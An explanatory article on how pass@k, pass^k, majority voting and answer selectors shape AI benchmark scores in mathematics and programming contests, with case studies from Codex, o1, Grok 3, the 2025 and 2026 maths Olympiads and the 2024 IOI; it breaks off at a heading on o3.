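# How repeated sampling, majority voting and answer selection raise AI scores in mathematics and coding

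## What a score means when a model gets more than one attempt

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same question many times and using all the answers, either to measure the model or to produce a single reply. The answers differ because a language model writes piece by piece and draws each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how much those draws vary. An evaluator needs a rule for turning the answers into a score, and the choice of rule can change the score substantially.

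*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a test set of 164 short programming problems. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 17% chance of passing that problem's tests on a single attempt, which is its score with one attempt. The same model scores 84% on the same problem if at least one of ten independent attempts must pass, and 3% if two attempts out of two must pass.

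The rule matters most in comparisons between different kinds of work. A mathematics question is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first, so extra attempts use only computing time. In an agentic task, a model takes a sequence of actions, each of which may change its environment, meaning the files, websites, machines or people that the actions affect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes an airline agent that questions a customer, checks the fare rules and rebooks a flight through the reservation system. If the agent cancels the wrong flight, its next attempt starts from a different situation. In a simulation, evaluators can resample by restoring the database and running another independent attempt from the same starting state, but an airline cannot do this when serving a real passenger.

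Researchers often summarize agents' progress as a task horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If one horizon is based on a mathematics score that allowed 64 attempts per question and another on an agent score that allowed only one, part of the difference between the horizons is due to the number of attempts.

### Ten runs of one question

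The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) equates it with what a user would get from a single query. Evaluators estimate it by running the question n times and dividing the number of correct runs, c, by n. If 3 of 10 runs are correct, the estimate is 0.30.

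Many papers average a model's score over a large number of runs, which makes the measurement more precise but gives the model no extra help. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.30, the expected score is 0.30 whether it is run 10 times or 200, but the standard error falls from about 0.14 to about 0.03. An average over 64 runs is therefore still a single-attempt score, unlike a vote over 64 answers, though a results table may label both "64".

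Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, as judged by the answer key. An evaluator could run exactly k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result is noisy. They drew 200 samples per problem and computed pass@k for k up to 100 with an unbiased estimator, averaged over problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the share of all possible k-run subsets that contain only failures. With 3 correct runs out of 10 and k = 5, 21 of the 252 five-run subsets contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Plugging the estimated success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.832 on the same data, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It underestimates pass@k on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and noise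 in the estimate therefore raises its average value.

For some jobs one success among several failures is worth little. A customer-service agent that issues the right refund on one call in three is a liability. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") for such work, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. Its estimator counts the subsets that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

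In the ten runs above, both attempts succeed in 3 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.067. When k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, and Yao and colleagues note that pass^1, pass@1 and the average score are the same. Increasing k can raise pass@k but not lower it, and the reverse is true of pass^k.

How fast pass@k and pass^k separate depends on how the successes are spread over the questions, which pass@1 does not measure. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, model A has a pass@k of 99.9% and a pass^k of 0.1%, while model B stays at 50% on both.

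On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use in software products, Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K3 averages 73.79% per attempt. It completes 87.62% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 58.82% in all three (pass^3). If every task had the same 73.79% chance of success, those last two figures would be about 98% and 40%. The actual gap between them is much narrower, so many of the tasks must be ones that Kimi-K3 almost always or almost never completes.

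Dragoi and colleagues make this exact. Let G(τ) be the fraction of problems on which the model's success rate is at least τ. They call this quantity Cover@τ, and they prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1−τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of G over all success rates. At k = 1 the weights are uniform. At k = 100, half of the weight falls on success rates below 0.7%, so pass@100 mostly measures whether the model ever gets a problem right. The same derivation gives pass^k weights of kτ^(k−1), which are concentrated at high success rates. In pass^8, half of the weight falls on success rates above 91%.

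The best sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied programs and pass@100 requires only one of 100 to be correct. If each score is reported at its own best temperature, the two scores describe different sets of answers.

### Picking an answer without the key

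Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A user who receives a hundred programs, with no indication of which one works, still has to find it. To return one answer, a system needs a selector, which chooses the answer to submit without access to the answer key. The selector can be a vote, a scoring model, a set of tests the system is allowed to see, or another model acting as judge.

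Codex provides a clean early measurement of the difference between generating a correct program and selecting it. A version further trained on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the selector chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability, and 77.5% when the selector used the grading tests themselves. Chen and colleagues describe the second method as selection by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. A user could get the 44.5% without the tests by generating 100 samples per problem, but would not get the other 33 points of pass@100 with the log-probability selector.

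A programmer who has written thorough tests before asking for the code could gain much of that 33 points, because the tests would act as an ordinary selector. Chen and colleagues defend the metric in roughly this way, comparing it to how people write software by trying, running the tests and fixing. The defence holds to the extent that the programmer's tests are as good as the grader's. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more sampling usually makes up for a selector that wrongly rejects correct programs, since another correct program will come along. More sampling does not help when the selector wrongly accepts faulty programs, because it cannot tell those that pass from correct ones.

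Researchers developed the metrics and the selectors over the same period. Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, but they contributed the unbiased estimator and a benchmark that made the metric standard. A few months later Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, trained a selector in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a generator on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a dataset released with the paper. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a test problem the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This method, called best-of-n selection, helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The paper separately reports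 "test@N", the share of problems solved at least once in N guesses, which is the same metric as pass@k.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that chooses an answer without a second model. It samples a set of worked solutions, compares only their final answers and submits the most common one. Later papers call this majority voting and write it maj@k or cons@k, although the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The 56.5% comes from greedy decoding, which builds a single answer from the most likely continuation at each step, so it differs slightly from an average over sampled runs.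 Voting needs answers that a program can match against one another, such as numbers or option letters. Two correct programs or proofs will rarely be identical, so voting on them requires another way to test whether they agree.

The ten runs from before show how the rules relate on a single question.

| Rule | What earns the credit | What picks the answer | Score with 3 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
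| pass@1 | one attempt is correct | nothing | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | at least one of five is correct | the answer key | 0.917 |
| pass^2 | both of two are correct | nothing | 0.067 |
| majority voting over 10 | the most frequent answer is correct | the vote | 1 if no wrong answer occurs three times or more, 0 if one occurs four times |
| best-of-10 | the top-ranked answer is correct | a scoring model, visible tests or a judge | 1 or 0, depending on the ranking |

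Pass@k keeps rising with more samples as long as the model has any chance of a correct answer, but a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further samples make the vote more likely to return it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling and argues that it sets the accuracy of most deployed systems, because few domains offer a sound automatic check. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a pass@k on the MATH benchmark of 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. Voting and learned scoring models levelled off at around 100 samples, so a user relying on either to select an answer would have seen almost none of that 15-point gain.

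Accuracy under best-of-n selection can fall as n grows. Cobbe and colleagues found that it rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier overrates. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that neither majority voting nor best-of-n selection is safe in general. They construct cases in which voting keeps failing however many samples it receives, and cases in which best-of-n selection with an imperfect scoring model gets worse as n grows. These are worst cases, and the gains that Wang and colleagues measured were large, but they show that more samples do not guarantee a better submitted answer. Di and colleagues also distinguish the number of samples from the number of submissions. A system may generate N candidates and be allowed to submit k of them, as in a programming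 contest that accepts several tries. Its score then depends on N, k and how it selects which candidates to submit.

The part of pass@k that depends on having the answer key can be small. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) measured it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with lettered options, using batches of five answers from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first answer was correct in 283 of 594 cases. A perfect selector would have reached 301, a gain of only three percentage points, because all five answers were the same letter in 520 of the batches. With so little to gain, two selectors did worse than taking the first answer. One, which used a language model, corrected 5 of the 18 cases where only a later answer was right, but it replaced 15 correct first answers with wrong ones and ended at 273. Majority voting also ended at 273.

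### Guessing when there are few possible answers

On a question with four options, a program that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@10 of 94%. Majority voting would leave its score at about 25%, since random picks favour no option. The higher pass@5 and pass@10 scores therefore come only from using the answer key to check whether any attempt is correct.

The same problem arises with numerical answers when only a few values are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability questions whose correct answers took just 30 different values. Its pass@k reached 100% within 8,192 attempts per question, but it solved a far smaller share of the questions in at least one-fifth of its attempts. The researchers conclude that pass@k at large k mixes ability with chance on such questions. They were challenging the claim that a model can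 solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it, which was based on its higher pass@k at very large k before the training.

A common precaution is to keep k moderate. Le and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 32 and stop at 32 themselves. This is reasonable for contest mathematics, where the range of possible answers is wide, but it helps much less on GPQA-Diamond, which they also include. Each question there has four options, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99.99% of the time. The sixteen models they report score between 50% and 85%, well below that, presumably because each model's samples concentrate on one or two options. A higher pass@32 on such a benchmark may only mean that a model spreads its guesses more widely.

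Removing multiple-choice questions is a cleaner remedy. Before computing pass@k, *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed every multiple-choice problem from MathVision, a set of mathematics questions with images, which left 114 problems. Guessing can also inflate scores on agentic benchmarks if a task ends in a yes-or-no answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes an audit rubric that rates a task as moderately guessable if uninformed guessing would pass it at least 10% of the time. With a 10% chance per attempt, a guesser has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (pass@10).

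## Mathematics contests: from voting over 64 answers to parallel reasoning inside the system

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question exam for strong high-school students in the United States. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which suits voting because two unrelated mistakes seldom lead to the same number. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported three scores on the 2024 AIME for o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With one sample per question, o1 averaged 74% (11.1 questions out of 15). A vote over 64 samples scored 83% (12.5 questions). Re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised the score to 93% (13.9 questions), which would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country.

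None of the three scores relied on the answer key to pick the answer, so a user with the budget could have obtained each of them, though the 93% also required the scoring function. But the number of samples differs by a factor of 1,000, and converting these scores into task horizons would give three different horizons for one model. OpenAI changed both the selector and the number of samples between the second and third scores, so the scores alone do not show which change produced the last ten points, although the arithmetic of voting suggests that it was mostly the selector.

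### How a vote wins or loses

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples, and the other 60% are spread over a dozen wrong answers with 5% each. In 64 samples, the right answer appears about 26 times, give or take 4, and each wrong answer about 3 times, give or take 2. A wrong answer would have to make up a gap of more than 20 votes to win, so majority voting almost always picks the right answer, even though a single attempt is right only 40% of the time.

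Now suppose that a misleading question draws 45% of the samples to one wrong answer and 40% to the right one. In 64 samples, the wrong answer leads by about 3 votes on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by about 7 votes in either direction, so the right answer still comes out ahead about a third of the time. As the number of samples increases, the average lead grows in proportion to it, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the wrong answer wins the vote more and more reliably.

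If p is the right answer's share of the samples and q is the share of the most common wrong answer, a normal approximation gives

P(vote is right) ≈ Φ( (p − q)√n / √(p + q − (p − q)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and no third answer comes close. The sign of p − q decides which answer wins in the end, and its size decides how many samples that takes.

| Right answer's share | Top wrong answer's share | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Vote over 1,000 | pass@64 |
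|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | over 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 40% | 45% | 67% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 33% | 4% | over 99.9% |

Pass@64 is the same for all four questions, but voting would almost always get the first two right and usually get the last one wrong. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 matters only when the top two answers are close. On most exam questions they are not, so a vote's total score tends to flatten early, as it did at around 100 samples in *Large Language Monkeys*. A scoring function can get past this limit by choosing an answer that only a minority of samples reached, provided it rates sound solutions above popular wrong ones. The scoring function therefore probably accounts for most of o1's rise from 83% to 93%.

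An exam score averages over many questions, and voting improves accuracy on some of them but reduces it on others. OpenAI published single-attempt scores and scores with a vote over 64 answers for three models. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 → 13.4 | 44.6 → 56.7 | 74.4 → 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6 → 56.1 | 73.3 → 78.3 | 77.3 → 78.0 |
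| Biology | 61.6 → 63.2 | 65.9 → 73.7 | 69.2 → 68.4 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 → 43.0 | 59.9 → 60.2 | 64.7 → 65.6 |
| Physics | 59.5 → 68.6 | 89.4 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 94.2 |

On AIME, o1-preview gained the most from voting. GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, gained only four points, presumably because its right answers were rarely common enough to win a vote. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of four-option science questions, o1 gained less than one point. With only three wrong options, mistakes are concentrated on a few answers, so a wrong answer can more easily win the vote. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, since o1-preview gained five points on the same questions.

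Voting lowered o1's biology score by 0.8 points, but GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so a single question moves the voted score by more than five points. The drop is too small to show whether voting suits biology.

### The Grok 3 chart

Five months after o1, the difference between a vote and a single attempt led to a public dispute. On 19 February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced two reasoning models, Grok 3 (Think) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think). The company had tested them on the 2025 AIME, released a week earlier, and reported 93.3% for Grok 3 (Think) at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning a vote over 64 samples.

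The chart accompanying this figure also showed competing models. According to the AI newsletter Data Phoenix, it compared voted scores of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for Grok 3 mini with a single-attempt score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini on its "high" setting. LatestLY's *Grok 3 benchmarks misleading* (2025) relays an OpenAI employee's complaint that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. When each model gets one attempt, the order reverses, with o3-mini-high at 86.6%, Grok 3 mini at 82% and Grok 3 at 77.3%. xAI had also published its own single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could find the reversal.

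Boris Power of OpenAI wrote on X that the Grok team had cheated and that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had indeed drawn its o1 charts this way, with the single-attempt score as a solid bar and the vote over 64 as a shaded extension. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) had remarked two months earlier that readers often missed this detail. LatestLY also cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though these compared its own models with one another.

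The defence fails because OpenAI's comparison favoured the other side. Data Phoenix explains that OpenAI gave majority voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini-high could beat it with a single attempt. This put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI used voting for the model it was promoting and not for the competitor. Nobody in the exchange provided o3-mini-high's score with 64 votes, so it remained unclear whether the model would have passed 93.3%.

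The single-attempt ranking is not very firm either. The 86.6% came from *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place and averages four attempts at each question. By the project's own uncertainty formula, a score near 85% on 30 questions has a standard error of more than six points, which is larger than the gap between o3-mini-high and Grok 3 mini. Voting raised Grok 3's score on the same set of questions by 16 points, much more than the gap between either Grok model and o3-mini-high.

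A commentator who posts as Teortaxes, and whose redrawn version of the chart had contributed to the dispute, raised a different objection. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Teortaxes argued that the computing behind o3-mini-high's own "pass@1" deserved more scrutiny. The "high" setting lets the model reason for longer before it answers, so two scores based on the same number of attempts can require different amounts of computing. The number of attempts became an even weaker guide to computing once developers began to run several attempts behind one reply.

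### Many samples behind one reply

In December 2024 OpenAI was already selling a more expensive version of o1 called o1 pro. Interconnects, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that o1 pro ran several responses in parallel and returned the most common answer. That account is second-hand, and OpenAI's own descriptions have been less detailed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the Pro version, which evaluators later tried on research mathematics, used parallel computing at answer time. It did not say how many samples the system generated or how it chose among them.

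xAI was a little more specific about Grok 4 Heavy, the larger of two versions of the model it released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* quotes the company's description of "several independent agents in parallel", which then cross-evaluate their outputs. Google has described Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, in similar terms: the system explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it gives a final answer. All three companies thus disclose that parallel reasoning takes place, but these descriptions do not give the number of lines of reasoning or the selection rule.

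This changes what pass@1 measures. If Grok 3 had generated its 64 samples and taken the majority vote internally, 93.3% would have been its single-attempt score, and xAI could have drawn it as a solid bar. Such a score is legitimate because the user sends one request and gets one answer, which the system picks without the answer key. But the label no longer indicates the price or how good the underlying model is. Scientific American reported that the regular Grok 4 cost $30 a month and the subscription that includes Heavy cost $300.

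Outside evaluators have found these systems difficult to test. xAI commissioned Epoch AI to study Grok 4's mathematics, with Epoch keeping editorial control, but Epoch had no API access to Grok 4 Heavy. xAI suggested sampling the standard Grok 4 several times and looking at the best solution. This is a rough substitute and probably overstates Heavy's performance. If the evaluator knows which solution is correct, the result is pass@k, whereas Heavy has to choose among its agents' outputs without knowing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of the MathArena project, describes a closer comparison. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, the project's researchers tested a Deep Think system alongside a best-of-32 baseline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and an agent that generates a proof, checks it and improves it. All three could draw on more than one attempt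 before submitting a proof.

The same difficulty came up among researchers who write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In January 2026, Xue (2026) asked in *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, what pass@n could mean for formal proofs, since no system would submit a proof that the checker had rejected. Jason Rute replied that pass@n is a valid way of proving theorems in this field. The user can run the checker, so finding one valid proof in n attempts counts as success, and no answer key is needed.

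But n has become ambiguous, because one run of a proving agent may contain thousands of calls to a language model. Rute said that some researchers write pass@64*1000 for 64 runs with 1,000 calls each, while others count only the runs and write pass@64. He named two systems, Hilbert and AlephProver, that use similar methods and amounts of computing but have very different values of n on the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a collection of formalised university competition problems. Another participant, Thomas Zhu, concluded that k in pass@k is no longer well defined for such agents. Researchers had begun to report cost instead for the newest results, which is a better basis for comparison, though Rute noted that prices depend on more than the amount of computing.

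By 2026 several systems had made the internal process explicit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two of them. Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, has separate parts that generate, verify and revise solutions, and it repeats this cycle. Nomos generates proofs in parallel, scores them and consolidates the results, but doesn't use feedback to revise individual proofs. Both systems have to evaluate the proofs themselves rather than take a vote.

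### The 2025 Olympiad

Developers have tried out such selectors most visibly at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants get six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Graders award up to 7 points for each proof, for a maximum of 42.

*MathArena* tested six publicly available models on the 2025 problems right after their release. For each proof it submitted, a model wrote 32 candidates, then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, picking the stronger one until only one was left after 31 comparisons. Human judges saw only the winner. The researchers repeated this four times for each problem, so each model generated 768 candidates to produce the 24 proofs that were graded.

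| Model | Average score out of 42 | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 16.0 | 53.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 107.99 |
| o3 (high) | 7.0 | 55.83 |
| o4-mini (high) | 6.0 | 25.84 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 131.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | 14.88 |

The costs appear to cover one pass through all six problems. Four passes with GPT-5 would then cost $214, or about $9 per submitted proof, close to the paper's figure of roughly $200 for 24 proofs. GPT-5 scored 16 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. A user could get scores like these six for the same money, because the models themselves chose which proofs to submit.

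How much the tournament added is less certain. One judge briefly looked through some of the 32 raw proofs and estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without selection. GPT-5 scored 38% with selection, which would mean the tournament roughly quadrupled its score. Epoch AI quotes earlier work by the MathArena team that found the method almost doubled performance. The lower figure is safer because it was measured. The judge also noticed that some discarded proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models were selecting on more than style.

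Grok 4's low score shows that the prompt can matter as much as the method of selecting answers. Many of its candidates gave only a final answer with no argument, and a tournament among 32 such candidates offers little to choose from. xAI proposed a short prompt it had used in training, and a second run with this prompt raised the score from 12% to 21%. MathArena published both scores but said the second was not comparable with those of the other models.

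Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.0 points out of 7 on the third problem across four graded runs, and gave a perfect proof in two of them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats the problem as solved "in a best-of-4 setting". In that setting human graders pick the best proof, so a user would not have known which of the four to submit. The average of 5.0 is a fairer estimate of the score a single submission would get.

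Against this background, two announcements in July 2025 looked startling. On 19 July OpenAI said an unreleased model had scored 35 points, and on 21 July Google said the same of an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which had solved five of the six problems perfectly. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered the competition and ran the problems itself. About one in ten human contestants won gold that year.

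OpenAI said that its model had followed the human rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. A time limit caps the total work a human can do, but a parallel system can run a thousand attempts in the time that one takes. Neither company said in its announcement how many attempts it had run. Google did say, in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that it had given Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

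A claim from outside the companies suggests that how a system uses its attempts can matter more than special training. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported gold-level performance from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and a program that had the model check and refine its proofs. MathArena had got 13.3 points from the same model by generating 32 candidates and choosing among them through a tournament. Epoch AI had not verified Yang's result in depth but found it plausible, partly because experts rated the first five problems that year as unusually easy. If the result holds, refining proofs in response to criticism added about 20 points over choosing among finished ones, though different people graded the two sets of proofs.

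### The 2026 Olympiad

At the Shanghai Olympiad in July 2026, the highest score claimed for an AI system rose to 42 out of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first perfect score to dots-note-3.0, a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company that runs the social network RedNote. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), based on an AFP report, names Huawei alongside Xiaohongshu. The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the papers, had to return their solutions by a deadline, and could not intervene while their systems worked. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. The companies' statements in these reports cover the rules and grading but not how many proofs either system wrote for each one it submitted.

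NVIDIA's entry scored lower, but its developers described it in full. Moshkov and colleagues built it from three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the general release and two they trained further on proofs. The system works only in natural language, without a formal checker, other tools or internet access.

1. Each of the three versions writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which call for different strategies, such as proving a set of lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. That gives 384 proofs in the first round.
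2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each, giving it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has fatal ones. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones, adds the judges' criticisms and asks all three versions for revisions. This produces up to 192 new proofs per round, for at most eight rounds in total.
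4. At the end, up to three finalists remain. All three versions mark each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest average of its 48 marks goes to the official graders.

The system can therefore generate up to 1,728 proofs for a problem that runs through all eight rounds. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30, one point above the gold cutoff. This is a single-attempt score in the sense that NVIDIA submitted one proof per problem, which the system chose without a reference solution.

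The system generated about 707 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) and used 1,464 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips to find all six proofs it submitted. Finishing the rounds that were already running brought the total to 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours. Each session lasted four and a half hours, but the four perfect proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the two proofs that earned one point each were ready within 100 minutes.

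In development tests, Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, whereas doubling the attempts of one version helped little. The arithmetic of voting suggests a similar result, because extra samples from the same model reduce random error but share the mistakes that model tends to make.

The team left the search running after the contest deadline. After almost eight and a half hours, and another 610 million tokens, it produced a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave this proof 4 points out of 7. That would have raised the total to 33, but the proof came hours after the deadline. The extra search did not improve the result on Problem 3.

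The selector could overrate answers. At the deadline, the system's internal scores totaled about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. A separate jury of AI models, which the team consulted afterwards, also produced a total of about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models scored the answers higher than the human graders did. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model-based judges miss the same errors, in which case adding more of them would not correct the problem.

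Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had also each scored a perfect 42 on the 2026 Olympiad problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that Das organised this test himself and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, whereas the IMO's own process had graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries. Model judges gave NVIDIA's proofs two points too many, and an error of that size would turn a 40 into a perfect score, though the four scores may well be right.

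## Programming olympiads: choosing 50 submissions from thousands of candidates

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. Contestants work alone on six problems in two five-hour sessions, and an automatic judge runs each program they submit on hidden tests. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among subtasks with easier or harder limits on the input, so a correct but slow program can earn part of the score. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and only their best result on each subtask counts.

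These rules make the contest scoring a form of pass@50, because each of the 50 submissions is run on the hidden tests and the best results count. The total can even exceed any single program's score, since points for different subtasks can come from different programs. An AI system that has written thousands of programs therefore needs a selector only to narrow them to 50. Outside a contest, other tests, such as those in a software repository, would have to replace the judge's hidden tests.

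DeepMind's AlphaCode generated about 100,000 programs per problem, submitted ten, and placed in the top 54% of participants on the contest site Codeforces (Samadi, Ficek et al., *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million per problem and did better than 85% of participants.

### o1-ioi at the 2024 Olympiad

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further on programming problems. Like the human contestants, the system had ten hours for the contest and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose its submissions.

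The system split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs. The paper's explanation of the method gives that number per subtask, but its report on the live contest gives it per problem. IOI problems had six or seven subtasks on average in 2025, so 10,000 per subtask would come to about 65,000 programs per problem and require more compute.

Next, the model wrote generators that produce random test inputs for each subtask and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. It did not know the correct outputs, but it could run every candidate on these inputs and put programs in the same cluster if their outputs matched every time. Programs in the same cluster will probably pass or fail the hidden tests together, even though their code may look quite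 different, so submitting two of them would usually waste a submission.

The system then ranked the clusters. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and lowered the score for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the public tests supplied with the problem. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already taken from it, so the system tried other clusters after repeated failures. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier years.

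Finally, o1-ioi submitted programs one at a time, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest. Once a program earned full marks on a subtask, the system stopped submitting for that subtask and used the program to check candidates for any broader subtask that included it. It discarded candidates whose outputs differed from the program's on the narrower subtask's inputs. The system could therefore use the judge's verdicts to improve its selection during the contest, which the rules allow.

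The selected submissions scored 213 points out of 600, which was in the 49th percentile and narrowly short of a bronze medal. Submitting 50 random candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. The 57-point difference is due to the selector, because the candidates and the number of submissions are the same in both cases.

OpenAI also calculated what o1-ioi would have scored with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection. That score was 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The 149 points above its actual score of 213 came from programs that o1-ioi had generated but its selector had not chosen. A perfect selector could have earned those points within the 50-submission limit, since each problem has far fewer than 50 subtasks. The actual selector gained little more than a quarter of the 206 points that a perfect one would have gained over random choice.

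The run that scored 362.14 submitted 200 times as many programs as the rules permit, so no contestant could have done the same. OpenAI reasonably presented the score as a sign of the model's potential, but it is easily confused with the result under contest rules. Samadi and colleagues, for example, write that o1-ioi achieved gold by generating up to 10,000 programs per problem and filtering them with clustering. In fact, the run with clustering scored 213, and the run that reached gold used no filtering.

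Codeforces ratings, which work much like Elo ratings in chess, give another measure of the selector. OpenAI estimated them by simulating past contests. Without a filter, o1-ioi reached 1807, ahead of 93% of competitors. Rejecting every program that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Under the Elo formula, the system with full selection would finish ahead of the unfiltered one in about 91% of contests.

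About 70% of that gain came from the public tests, which any user can run. The clustering and scoring added the remaining 122 rating points. Even the 1807 rating reflects multiple attempts, since the simulation allowed ten submissions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any passed.

### How o3 tested its own programs

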